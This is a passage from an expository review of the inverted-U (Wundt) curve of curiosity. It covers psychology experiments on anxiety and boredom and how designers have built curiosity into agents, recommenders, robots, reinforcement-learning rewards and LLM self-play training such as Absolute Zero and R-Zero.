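It is also hard to show that novelty itself puts people off, because strange things are often more likely to mean bad news, as with an unfamiliar noise from a car engine. If people are less curious about the strangest items in an experiment, they may be avoiding bad news rather than strangeness. To tell which, researchers would have to keep the expected outcome the same while varying how strange or complex the items were.

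Mildly unpleasant subjects don't seem to make people less willing to wait for an answer. Marvin and Shohamy (2016), in *Curiosity and Reward*, gave 81 people 69 trivia questions and let them wait 10 to 30 seconds for each answer or skip it. The odds of waiting were about 31 per cent higher for questions on positive subjects than for neutral ones, even when people were equally curious. For negative subjects, the odds were practically the same as for neutral ones. But the negative questions were only slightly negative, with an average rating of 3.4, compared with 4.1 for neutral questions, on a scale where 1 was very negative.

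### Anxious or bored?

People who turn away from something because it is too complex may not be anxious. Someone listening to a lecture on tax law in a language they barely speak, for example, is more likely to be bored than afraid. The psychologists Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson explain that tasks that are too hard bore people because, like tasks that are too easy, they make it difficult to keep paying attention.

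Counting boredom as a kind of aversion because it is unpleasant would keep the theory's name but change its claim. Spielberger and Starr's second system produces anxiety, and anxious people usually keep watching whatever worries them, whereas bored people forget about the stimulus and look for something else. Boredom at both ends of the curve is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people are under-aroused at one end and over-aroused at the other. A researcher can't tell from a participant's report of boredom whether the stimulus was too simple or too complex.

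Anxiety is a better explanation when the stimulus might do some harm. It explains why people avoid a growling dog or a suspicious parcel, and it may partly explain how they react to strangers and unfamiliar places. Boredom or a lack of understanding seems a more natural explanation for the fall in curiosity about patterns, trivia questions and lectures. If so, a single curve covering all of these stimuli would fall for different reasons depending on the stimulus.

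### The experiment still needed

None of these studies measured approach, pleasure and anxiety separately in the same people across the whole range of intensity. Researchers could do so by adding these measures to the test of the curve within individuals, using items that are all equally harmless. They could measure approach by how long people stay and whether they pay to learn more. Pleasure would need a scale with a neutral midpoint, such as the one from "very aversive" to "very happy" that van Lieshout and colleagues suggest. For anxiety, they could combine ratings with skin conductance, and ask about boredom and confusion separately.

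If anxiety starts to rise only well after curiosity has begun to fall, it can't be the cause of the fall. If anxiety rises earlier, it might be the cause, but people could also be anxious because they don't understand the items. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change anxiety without changing the items. For example, they could threaten people with a mild electric shock unrelated to the items, or give some people an anti-anxiety drug and others a placebo.

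Under the two-system account, calming people should make them much more willing to explore baffling things but hardly any more willing to explore dull ones. In the account's worked example, halving aversion at every intensity moves the peak from 0.43 to about 0.48. It raises the value of a very intense stimulus (0.9) from −0.24 to 0.38, but leaves the value of a very mild one (0.1) at about 0.11. A drug that only made people livelier or sleepier would probably change their interest in both baffling and dull things.

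Some participants should also receive a hint about the most baffling items, like the clue in Silvia's poem experiment. If people give up because they are lost or bored, the hint should restore their curiosity even if their anxiety stays the same, and reducing their anxiety without a hint should have very little effect on their curiosity.

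## How designers have built the curve into machines

A designer can change a machine's reward and aversion separately, which psychologists have not yet managed with people. Since 2001 a few designers have built the Wundt curve into programs, usually by writing a formula for each system and subtracting aversion from reward. Such programs show how an agent behaves if its curiosity follows the curve, but they aren't evidence that human curiosity does.

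### Patterns, doorways and galleries

A Spirograph is a toy that draws looping patterns with a pen set in a toothed wheel that rolls around a ring. It can make far more patterns than anyone would want to look through. Rob Saunders and John Gero's *A Curious Design Agent* (2001) describes a program that searched the patterns of a simulated Spirograph, using the novelty of what it found to guide what it drew next.

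An agent of this kind keeps a memory of the patterns it has seen. It compares each new pattern with the memory and treats the mismatch, $N$, as the pattern's novelty. Its interest in the pattern is then a reward minus a punishment:

$$H(N)=\frac{R_{max}}{1+e^{-r(N-n_R)}}-\frac{P_{max}}{1+e^{-p(N-n_P)}}$$

Here $R_{max}$ and $P_{max}$ are the ceilings, $n_R$ and $n_P$ the thresholds, and $r$ and $p$ the steepness of the two curves. The formula is the worked example of the two-system account, with novelty in place of overall intensity. A designer can change the thresholds to make one agent that prefers slight variations and another that prefers bolder ones.

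The Creativity Post's *Artificial Creative Systems* contrasts curious agents with earlier creative programs, which tried to maximise a fixed measure of quality. Such a program can stop once it has found the best design, but a curious agent keeps searching because a design becomes less interesting once it is stored in the agent's memory.

The boredom comes from the memory, though, so an agent with no punishment term would also tire of old patterns. The punishment term stops the agent from always preferring the oddest thing it can find.

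In *Designing for interest and novelty*, Saunders and Gero used a similar agent to explore how crowds behave at doorways. How a crowd jams or flows can be hard to predict from the shape of the door, which gives the agent something to be curious about. In *Curious agents and situated design evaluations*, they later used curious agents as art gallery visitors to judge how well a curator had arranged an exhibition. The order of the works matters because a painting is less novel to an agent that has just seen similar ones.

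### One cycle of a curious game character

Mary Lou Maher, Kathryn Merrick and Saunders combined the curve with learning. Their agents, described in *Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents*, include computer game characters that choose their own activities instead of following a script. Each agent repeats a cycle of four stages: sensation, curiosity, learning and activation.

Suppose a character in a village is standing by a tree and has just swung an axe. Sensation turns the game's raw data into a description of the current state and of what has changed. The change is called an event, in this case the appearance of a log on the ground.

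Curiosity then gives the event a novelty and an interest. Novelty comes from a model of habituation that Stanley published in 1976:

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt}=\alpha(N_0-N)-S$$

$N$ is the event's novelty and $N_0$ is its starting value. $S$ is 1 while the event is happening and 0 otherwise, so novelty drops with repetition and recovers during a break. $\tau$ sets how quickly novelty changes, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it recovers. The agent puts this novelty value into the Wundt curve to get the event's interest, which it uses as its reward.

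Learning uses the previous state, the action and this reward to update the character's policy, its rule for what to do in each situation. If the log was interesting, the character becomes more likely to swing the axe the next time it is beside a tree. Activation picks an action from the updated policy, and the cycle repeats.

The table below shows the reward for the log over repeated cycles. It uses the reward and aversion curves from the two-system worked example, with $N_0=1$, $\alpha=1.05$ and $\tau=5$ cycles, all chosen for illustration.

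| Earlier cycles with a log | Novelty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The reward takes several cycles to rise and fall, which suits Maher, Merrick and Saunders' aim of holding the learner's attention on one goal long enough to learn a policy for it. After ten logs, the character has little reason to keep chopping. If it then spends three cycles doing something else, novelty climbs back to about 0.55 and the reward to about 0.43, so the character may well return to the tree.

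The start is more awkward because, with these settings, the first two logs bring a punishment, which teaches the character not to swing the axe. To discover that chopping is interesting, it has to keep trying punished actions now and then, as reinforcement learners usually do to some extent. A designer could avoid the problem by starting novelty at 0.6 or by weakening the aversion, but either change removes the part of the curve below zero.

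Maher, Merrick and Saunders also put a curious agent in charge of a virtual meeting room in the online world Second Life. Trial and error would be a nuisance in a meeting room, so this agent learned from examples of what people did there. It used curiosity to choose which examples to learn from and which situations to act on.

Merrick (2010) later compared four sources of motivation on a small Lego robot and remarked that researchers had rarely made such comparisons. The robot explored in different ways depending on whether it sought novelty, interest or competence.

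### A robot that asks for comfort

Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014) returned to Berlyne's idea of arousal in *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*. Their robot, a small humanoid called Nao, stood at a table of coloured cubes and balls. It could step sideways to seven positions, each with a different view of the objects.

Two neural networks tried to learn whatever the robot was looking at. One recalled the closest scene in its memory, and the other sorted scenes into types. The robot's "stimulation", $S_t$, was the average of the first network's error and the amount by which the second had to change. Its arousal $A_t$ was a running average of stimulation:

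$$A_t=\frac{\tau A_{t-1}+S_t}{\tau+1}$$

With $\tau=9$, for example, if stimulation jumped from 0.2 to 0.8, arousal would rise from 0.2 to only 0.26 after one step and to 0.59 after ten steps (about three seconds). The averaging stops the robot from reacting abruptly to every change.

At low arousal the robot moved on to another view. At medium arousal it stood still and kept learning. At high arousal it looked around for a human "caregiver", who could comfort it by showing their face or touching its head. While comfort was above a small threshold, a different rule applied:

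$$A_t=A_{t-1}-a\,C_t$$

where $C_t$ is comfort and $a$ its strength. Stimulation doesn't appear in this rule, so a comforted robot calmed down however strange the objects in front of it were.

This robot uses two thresholds that divide arousal into three ranges, instead of a Wundt curve. It also responds to too much novelty by looking for help, which neither of Berlyne's systems does. If nobody comes, it eventually calms itself, but more slowly than with help.

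Comfort could also interrupt learning. In earlier experiments with a robot dog, a responsive human tended to draw the robot away from the most novel and complex places. This follows from the thresholds, because the robot moves on once its arousal drops far enough, whether or not it has finished learning. Hiolle and colleagues concluded that neither constant attention nor complete neglect was ideal. By the end of every run, the robot dog had learned everything in its surroundings and spun around in what they call a "bored state".

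They therefore varied how long comfort lasted. Comfort faded quickly in a "needy" robot and slowly in an "independent" one. If comfort starts at 1 and halves at each step, it drops below the threshold of 0.1 in about a second, but if it loses a tenth of its value at each step, it takes nearly seven seconds. People who tried both kinds of robot dog preferred the needy one on average, because it seemed more responsive. Their preference is a reason to give a companion robot some anxiety, but it isn't evidence that anxiety helps the robot learn.

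### Avoiding boredom and avoiding anxiety

Qiong Wu and Chunyan Miao reduced the curve to two principles they called Avoidance of Boredom and Avoidance of Anxiety. In their simplest form, the principles require only a lower and an upper limit on stimulus intensity. An agent with limits of 0.3 and 0.7 would ignore an item at 0.1 as too dull and an item at 0.9 as too strange. It could treat everything between the limits alike, in which case it would have a preferred range but no single peak.

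Wu wanted machines to turn away from some things, as people do. Wu observes that most learning programs always try to learn and are built on the assumption that there is something to learn, whereas people sometimes lack the will or realise that they know too little to benefit. A program meant to arouse a student's curiosity has to allow for this.

Wu and Miao's own programs don't always follow both principles. One was a virtual companion that looked for interesting things for a student to learn and tried to keep the student from feeling lost. Abbas and Niu's *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2019) lists it among the models in which curiosity rises linearly with stimulation.

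Another was the Curious Extreme Learning Machine, which learns to sort examples into categories by adding and removing the units ("neurons") of a small neural network. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the program measures four collative variables for each example and then follows one of three rules:

- If the example is very novel, the program is unsure about it and its answer is badly wrong, it adds a neuron.
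- If the example is familiar but two answers compete and the program picks the wrong one, it deletes the neuron most responsible.
- Otherwise, it adjusts the connections it already has.

This classifier was more accurate than several standard ones and used fewer neurons, but it depended on well-chosen thresholds. In the first rule, all the thresholds for novelty and surprise are minimums, so a bizarre example gets at least as strong a response as a mildly unusual one, and the program never avoids anything for being too strange.

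### Recommending something a little surprising

Online shops and music services predict what people will like from what they liked before, so they tend to offer more of the same. Some designers have used curiosity to widen the range of suggestions. Sun and colleagues review five such recommenders, and Abbas and Niu built a sixth.

| What makes an item intriguing | Is there a peak? | Reported gain | Reported cost |
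|---|---|---|---|
| A health story combines topics that rarely occur together | No | Users explored new interests in a simulation | None given |
| A friend rates the item unexpectedly highly | No | Precision, coverage and diversity | Accuracy of predicted ratings |
| Friends' ratings of the item disagree | No | More precision and diversity than the previous system | Coverage did not improve |
| A piece of music is novel to the user | Yes | Better match to each user's taste for novelty; lists differ more between users | Precision |
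| The item is novel and friends' opinions conflict | Yes | Diversity | Accuracy |
| A book has a surprising mix of topics | Yes | Books that users had rated highly, held back for the test, rank higher | Agreement with users' ratings |

Precision is the share of recommended items that suit the user, and coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system ever recommends. Diversity improved in systems with and without a peak, so the peak may not be the cause. A recommender that weighs anything besides predicted ratings will usually produce a more varied list.

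The music recommender, known as the probabilistic curiosity model, gave each user their own curve. It calculated a song's novelty from how often and how recently the user had played the song and its artist, and from how closely the song's tags matched those of their earlier choices. It then fitted a beta distribution to the novelty of what they had chosen:

$$f(x)\propto x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$$

where $x$ is novelty from 0 to 1. If $a$ and $b$ are both above 1, the curve has a single peak at $(a-1)/(a+b-2)$. A user with $a=3$ and $b=2$ would have a peak at 0.67. With other values the curve can also rise throughout, fall throughout or dip in the middle, so the data can show that a user has no peak. But the curve can never go below zero, so it has no aversion.

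Abbas and Niu applied the same idea to books. They treated a book as a set of topics and measured how surprising each pair of topics was:

$$s=-\log_2\frac{p(e_1,e_2)}{p(e_1)\,p(e_2)}$$

The probabilities came from about five million Wikipedia articles. If religion appeared in 10 per cent of articles and love poems in 1 per cent, both would appear together by chance in 0.1 per cent. If they appeared together in only 0.025 per cent, the pair would have a surprise of 2 bits. Each book was given the surprise of its most surprising pair of topics, reduced for users who had often read about those topics.

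Abbas and Niu then fitted a beta curve for each of 127,627 Amazon customers, based on the books that customer had rated. The five curves they show have peaks ranging from about 0.2 to 0.7. They had an ordinary recommender pick 100 candidate books for each customer, then reordered these by how close each book's surprise was to the customer's peak.

To test the reordering, Abbas and Niu held back a random selection of each user's rated books, then mixed up to ten of the highly rated ones into the 100 candidates. Reordering moved these books nearer the top with all three recommenders they tried. But this shows only that the held-back books were about as surprising as the others the user had rated. Abbas and Niu did not test whether the peak helps, which would require comparing their method with one that simply preferred the most surprising candidates.

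Reordering made the recommendations match users' ratings much less closely. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the recommended books with the order of the user's own ratings, is 1 if the two orders agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The three recommenders scored between 0.07 and 0.13 before reordering and between 0.006 and 0.008 after it. Ignoring ties, they put between 53 and 57 per cent of pairs in the right order before and barely more than 50 per cent after. The drop is unsurprising, because sorting by distance from the peak discards the original order. A weighted mixture of the two would presumably have reduced the agreement less.

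With two of the three recommenders, different users' lists also became slightly more alike. Abbas and Niu had expected the opposite, and suggest that the method favoured a small set of popular books. Adjusting surprise for each user's reading history made the lists differ more than using the same surprise score for everyone.

A deeper problem with inferring a curiosity curve from people's past choices is that those choices depend on what was available. Abbas and Niu found that most books in their collection clustered around a moderate level of surprise, so someone who picked books at random would seem to prefer moderate surprise. Suppose a shop has 80 moderately surprising books and 10 very surprising ones, and a customer buys 10 moderately surprising books and 5 very surprising ones. The fitted curve would peak at moderate surprise, even though the customer bought half of the very surprising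 books and only an eighth of the moderately surprising ones. Dividing the number of books chosen at each level by the number on offer would correct this.

### An equation with the anxiety upside down

The recommender that combines novelty with friends' conflicting opinions comes closest to the two-system account, because it calculates reward and anxiety separately. It is called the stimulus-evoked curiosity mechanism. Intensity is a weighted average of an item's novelty and its conflict. Novelty depends on how different the item is from those the user has rated lately, and conflict is

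$$1-\left|\frac{Pos-Neg}{Pos+Neg}\right|$$

where $Pos$ and $Neg$ are the strengths of friends' favourable and unfavourable ratings. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, conflict is 0.5, and if they are equal, it is 1. This captures only part of Berlyne's idea, since he thought that conflict also grows with the strength of the competing responses. Two friends who disagree mildly produce the same score as two who disagree violently.

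Sun and colleagues print the two systems as

$$Reward=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_R(x-x_R)}} \qquad Anxiety=\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta_A(x-x_A)}}$$

where $x$ is intensity, $x_R$ and $x_A$ are a user's thresholds, and $\theta_R$ and $\theta_A$ set the steepness. If both steepness constants are positive, the anxiety term falls as intensity rises. It is close to 1 for the dullest items and close to 0 for the most intense, so it behaves more like calm than anxiety.

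Sun and colleagues describe curiosity as the two terms taken together, without printing the sum. Since $1/(1+e^{z})$ equals $1-1/(1+e^{-z})$, adding them gives

$$1+\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_R(x-x_R)}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_A(x-x_A)}}$$

This is a rising reward minus a rising aversion, plus 1, so the formula produces an inverted U if the reward threshold is lower than the aversion threshold and the curves are equally steep. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6 and a steepness of 10, the sum is about 1.05 at zero intensity, peaks at 1.64 at an intensity of 0.45, and returns to 1.05 at 0.9. Subtracting the anxiety term, as its name might suggest, would give a curve that only rises.

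The constant is harmless if the system adds curiosity to a user's predicted rating, because every item gets the same bonus. The ceilings matter more because both equal 1, so reward and aversion cancel at very high intensities and the strangest item scores about the same as the dullest. Sun and colleagues' theory has a higher ceiling for aversion than for reward, which makes very intense stimuli unpleasant. Matching the theory would require an aversion ceiling above 1, such as the 1.3 in the worked example.

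The recommender's experiments reportedly produced individual curves consistent with the theory. This is some support for a peak, because the fitted thresholds could have come out in the wrong order and given a dip instead. The results can't support the negative tail, because the formula as printed cannot produce one.

### How many curious agents have a peak?

Sun and colleagues also provide a 23-row table of methods for making reinforcement-learning agents curious. Most rows give the formula for an intrinsic reward, but two give a rule for choosing which stored experiences the agent should train on again.

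| How the reward or priority behaves | Rows |
|---|---|
| Rises with novelty, uncertainty, information gained, error or change | 19 |
| Falls with novelty | 1 |
| Rises for one policy and falls for a rival policy | 1 |
| Rises with the estimated chance of success | 1 |
| Aims at middling difficulty | 1 |

A common formula in the first group makes the reward proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has visited a state. If the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Another formula bases the reward on the squared error of the agent's prediction, so an error twice as large earns four times as much. Under both formulas, the reward can fall as a state becomes familiar, but it never falls because a state is too new.

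The printed reward formula for EX², one of the methods in this group, seems to have its sign reversed. EX² trains a classifier to tell a new state from all earlier ones, and a state that is easy to tell apart counts as novel. The printed reward is $-\alpha\log D$. If $D$ is the classifier's probability that the state is the new one, a novel state has a $D$ near 1 and gets almost no reward. The count above follows the method's stated aim, which is to reward novelty.

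SMiRL gives an agent less reward for novel states, which encourages it to stay in familiar, stable ones. This helps the agent keep its balance while walking, but in an environment where little changes, it could get a high reward by doing nothing.

Only AMIGO targets an intermediate level. It has a "teacher" that sets goals and a "student" that tries to reach them. The teacher earns a reward if the student takes at least a certain number of steps to reach the goal, and a penalty if the student gets there sooner or fails. The required number of steps rises as the student improves. The formula in the table leaves out the penalty for failure, which discourages goals that are too hard. The teacher's reward therefore peaks at an intermediate task difficulty rather than an intermediate stimulus novelty, and the student has no aversion mechanism.

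Sun and colleagues acknowledge that most of these rewards correspond only to the reward system, and they recommend penalising stimuli that are too intense. They cite the method with two rival policies as one that considered the aversion system. Its "explore" policy receives a reward of $-\log p$ for an observation with probability $p$, and its "control" policy receives $\log p$. The first looks for surprises and the second tries to restore order, which gives the agent harder and harder situations to master. But neither reward has a peak, and they can't be combined into one as Berlyne's systems can, because they add up to zero for any observation.

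Two later papers also leave out the peak. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) describes simulated agents that try to predict whether they are about to encounter something. An agent with confidence $p$ in its prediction receives a reward of $1-p$ if it is right and $p^n$ if it is wrong. For $n=2$ and a confidence of 90 per cent, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.81 respectively. The biggest surprises therefore bring the largest rewards, whereas on a Wundt curve they would be aversive. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four features that recur in definitions of computational curiosity: the agent has a model that predicts its surroundings, updates the model continually, is rewarded when the model improves, and takes that reward into account when choosing actions. An agent can have all four without preferring stimuli of intermediate intensity.

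## Is a peak at middling intensity a good design target?

An agent whose reward keeps rising with novelty can spend all its time on things it can't learn. A reward that peaks at middling intensity steers the agent away from these things and from what it already knows. A designer may want that whether or not human curiosity works the same way. Most designers of curious agents have left out the peak, but that doesn't show that their agents are better off without it.

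A reward that peaks in the middle also takes little computation. Suppose an agent can practise three tasks, at which it succeeds 2, 50 and 98 per cent of the time. The formula $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the success rate, gives these tasks rewards of 0.02, 0.25 and 0.02, so the agent practises the second. It needs only the current success rate for each task, with no record of earlier rates. If all the tasks have the same S-shaped learning curve, this rule also picks the one on which the agent is improving fastest. But in practice, tasks have different learning curves, and some can't be learned at all.

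### Where to put the peak

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, write a preference for intermediate novelty as

$$r=C_1e^{-C_2(E-E_\sigma)^2}$$

where $E$ is the error of the agent's latest prediction and $E_\sigma$ is the error it likes best. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ set the height and width of the peak. With $C_1=1$, $C_2=0.1$ and a preferred error of 5, an error of 5 earns a reward of 1, while errors of 0 and 10 both earn 0.08.

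Oudeyer and Kaplan object that an engineer has to set the preferred error by intuition, and that a single value may not suit everything a robot senses. An error of 5 could be large for the position of the robot's arm but trivial for the brightness of the room.

The best setting also changes as the agent learns. A beginner whose errors are all around 20 gets almost no reward for anything, so the curve can't guide it. An expert whose errors have dropped below 1 on everything learnable gets the most reward from whatever stays near 5, which may be pure noise.

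Designers can avoid the problem of scale by using success rates, which always run from 0 to 1. They can also raise the target as the agent improves, as AMIGO does. But neither change shows whether the agent can learn a task at all.

### The noisy television

Hou, An and Du (2025) trace the noisy-TV problem to a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. An agent can gather more data to reduce its uncertainty about the layout of a maze, but not its uncertainty about what static on a television will show next. In some versions of the problem, the agent also has the remote control, so it can produce something unpredictable at any time.

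The simplest noisy television is a fair coin, for which $P(1-P)$ stays at its maximum of 0.25 forever. The reward for a learnable skill reaches that value only when the agent succeeds half the time, and is lower before and after. An agent that always picks the highest reward will therefore end up tossing coins, although its learning progress there is zero.

A curve based on prediction error can do better. If static is much less predictable than the agent's preferred level, the agent finds it too intense and leaves. This is probably the best argument for giving a machine the downward slope. But weaker noise, close to the preferred level, would still hold the agent's attention, and the agent would also reject things that are difficult but learnable.

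The harm that a noisy television does varies considerably between studies. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel. The agents, which sought high prediction errors, learned much more slowly, though with enough time they sometimes still learned to collect the maze's reward. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a milder effect. A novelty-seeking agent spent about two to four times as long in the television's room as a goal-seeking agent, but the television lowered its success rate by only about 11 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for the goal-seeking agent.

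### Rewarding progress instead

Oudeyer and Kaplan propose rewarding a fall in prediction error instead, which removes the need to choose a preferred level. But simply comparing a robot's recent errors with its earlier ones can give a false measure of learning. If the robot watches a leaf blowing in the wind, with an error of 8, and then turns to a white wall, with an error of 0, the program would record a large improvement even though the robot has learned nothing.

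Schmidhuber's solution was to test the same prediction twice, just before and just after the agent learns from the result. Oudeyer and his colleagues instead grouped similar situations and tracked the errors within each group, so that a robot watching leaves, for example, compares its errors only with its earlier errors about leaves.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested Schmidhuber's solution in a grid of 900 squares. Each square in the learnable half always showed the same pattern of 200 binary pixels, while each square in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The table gives some of the average errors on the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

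| What the agent sought | Final error |
|---|---|
| High prediction error | 7.11 |
| Squares it had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| A fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above the estimated noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of about 7.07, so the agent that sought high errors had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half.

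Seeking progress did much better than that but worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noisy measurements of progress, each based on a single pattern. An update also brings the agent's prediction closer to the pattern it has just seen, even if that pattern will never return, so random squares can appear to bring progress. Moving at random was also hard to beat because the grid had no obstacles.

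Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network, the "critic", to estimate how much error will remain on each square after learning. The agent's reward is its current error minus this estimate. On random squares the estimate soon rose to about 7.07, which left almost no reward. On learnable squares the reward is largest where the agent has the most left to learn. The agent therefore avoids random squares without preferring a middling level of error.

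Bhaskara and Wang did not test a reward with a peak. Once the agent had learned a little, a peak at an error of about 3 might have worked well, because it would have favoured half-learned squares over random ones. But an untrained model that guesses 0.5 has the same error in both halves, so at the start any reward based only on the size of the error would be the same in both. The designer would also have to know in advance not to set the peak near 7.

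Hou and colleagues tested a less noisy measure of progress, in which a second network estimates how large the error would have been before the latest update. One of their tests used a simulated car in a valley, with and without an extra action that replaced the car's true position and speed with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent reached. The table shows four of the seven methods.

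| What the agent sought | Regions reached without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from states in its memory | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Prediction error in features it could control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress suffered least from noise, but without noise it ranked only fifth of the seven. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version could be luck, since there were only five runs and their results varied widely. A designer who knows that an environment contains little randomness might reasonably choose another reward.

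Progress measures are also based on past performance, so they are a poor guide to untried activities and to skills that improve slowly at first. Ten and colleagues point out that even methods that predict progress in new situations do so from past progress in similar ones. *Active learning and artificial curiosity*, a page on Oudeyer's website, says progress is very hard to estimate efficiently because it differs between activities and changes over time.

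### Comparing rewards in simulated worlds

*Merits of curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea, compared agents driven by six different intrinsic rewards in randomly generated worlds of 100 places. Some worlds had a room that was easy to fall into and hard to leave, some had a room with exits to many other places, and some had a room where actions could have random results. It scored each agent on how quickly it visited every place, how accurate its model of the world became, and how evenly it spread its time.

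On average, agents that sought information gain did best at the first two, and agents that sought novelty did best at the third. An equal mixture of the two rewards came close to the best result in every type of world. Agents that sought surprise also explored well, but once they had learned enough about the world, they tended to stay in the random room, which is the noisy-TV problem. Information gain avoids this because random results eventually stop changing the agent's model.

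Novelty-seekers were among the best at exploring and modelling the world when its places lay along a line, but among the worst when its paths branched like a tree. They tended to go somewhere they already knew to be fairly new rather than try an unknown action, so they could miss whole branches.

None of the six rewards is highest at a middling level of novelty or surprise, so Gruaz and colleagues' results don't test the inverted U directly. But the results make it unlikely that one peak would suit every agent. A designer who found the best setting in one environment would have to check it again in each new one.

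Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, focused on the dull end of the curve and gave agents a form of boredom. They compare their method to a child throwing balls for a dog. The child enjoys seeing the dog get better at predicting the throws, but once the dog can predict them all, the child has to invent new ones. One network predicts the result of each action, and a second predicts the result without knowing the action. The agent earns a reward when the second network improves, so familiar results gradually lose their value.

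After 128 runs, the bored agents' models had an average error of 1.24 per cent, against 1.29 per cent for agents that followed learning progress and about 22 per cent for agents that moved at random. The bored agents' improvement over those that followed learning progress is statistically significant but tiny.

Yu and colleagues also gave some agents rewards drawn at random from the bored agents' records for the same point in the run, regardless of what the agents had just done. These agents still reached 1.30 per cent, so most of the advantage over random movement can't have come from which things the agents found boring. The simulator had no randomness, so the experiment can't show how bored agents would cope with a noisy television. This kind of boredom also doesn't produce the curve's downward slope, because it makes familiar things less attractive but never makes anything too intense.

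*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that a machine should be curious about a particular thing it doesn't know, and stop being curious about it once it finds out. Its curiosity should also be short-lived, lead it to seek out situations that make it curious, and contribute to coherent learning over the long term. Someone who finishes a gripping novel, for example, no longer wonders how it ends, but may go back to the bookshop for a different one.

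A preferred level of novelty can't produce all this behaviour, because it doesn't specify what the agent is trying to find out. Ady and colleagues treat specific curiosity as either on or off, so it has no level that could peak. A peak might still help determine which questions switch it on.

### Language models and middling difficulty

Problems of middling difficulty are also useful for training large language models, for a reason that has little to do with curiosity. Developers often let a model attempt a maths or programming problem several times and reward the correct answers. One common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, so the comparison provides no training signal if the attempts all succeed or all fail.

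Suppose three of a model's eight attempts at a task succeed and earn a reward of 1 each, while the other five earn 0. Training makes the successful attempts more likely, because their reward is above the average of 0.375, and the failed ones less likely, because theirs is below it. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the comparison does not change the model.

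For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of getting no signal from eight attempts is

$$p^8+(1-p)^8$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is under 1 per cent when $p$ is 50 per cent, 43 per cent when $p$ is 10 or 90 per cent, and 92 per cent when $p$ is 1 per cent. The average variance of the rewards within a group of attempts is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the inverted U here follows from arithmetic alone. More attempts widen the useful range of $p$. When $p$ is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 8 per cent with eight attempts and 47 per cent with 64.

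Some systems also let a model write its own problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both set and solve programming problems, and used a Python program to check the answers. The model gets no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solves. For any other problem, the reward is 1 minus its success rate at solving it.

R-Zero, a similar system by Huang and colleagues, uses a different reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives it as

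$$1-2\left|m-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $m$ is the probability of the solver's most common answer. The table estimates $m$ from eight attempts.

| Number of attempts out of eight | Absolute Zero, if this many succeed | R-Zero, if this many give the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward peaks when half of the attempts agree, whereas Absolute Zero's keeps rising as success becomes rarer, then drops to zero if every attempt fails. On average, this drop is gradual, because the chance that all eight attempts fail rises steadily as problems get harder. The average reward for a problem with a true success rate of $p$ is $1-p-(1-p)^8$, which peaks at a success rate of about 26 per cent. With 64 attempts, it would peak at about 6 per cent. The difficulty that earns the most reward therefore depends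 partly on how many attempts the developers can run.

Zhao and colleagues' method raised the average maths scores of two models with about 7 billion parameters by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although the models had practised only on programming problems. The system also scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on problems chosen by people. These gains came from the whole system, including the automatic checking, so they don't show that its reward works better than one that peaks at 50 per cent.

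Another weakness of R-Zero's reward is that it measures agreement among the solver's answers rather than their correctness. If the solver's attempts split evenly between two wrong answers, the problem-setter gets the highest possible reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* objects that such a reward shows only how confused the solver is. The paper's system is meant to learn when and how to use tools, which a confusing problem may not teach.

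Language models can also face a version of the noisy-television problem. If a model can only guess at a true-or-false question, it will succeed about half the time, and both reward formulas will score the question as worth practising. Its success rate is the same whether it is about to learn how to answer the question or never will.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses goals by progress. Its agent is a language model that acts in a small text-based world called Little-Zoo. A separately trained version of the language model estimates the agent's chance of success at each goal. The change from an earlier estimate measures past progress, which the method uses as a substitute for future progress. Because the estimating model treats goals with similar meanings alike, practice at one goal also changes the estimates for related ones, which partly solves the problem of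 goals the agent has never tried.

The agent mastered every goal in Little-Zoo with this method. Older ways of estimating progress failed unless experts had sorted the goals into groups. But the baselines Gaven and colleagues describe all followed progress too, so the comparison doesn't show that progress is a better guide than middling difficulty.

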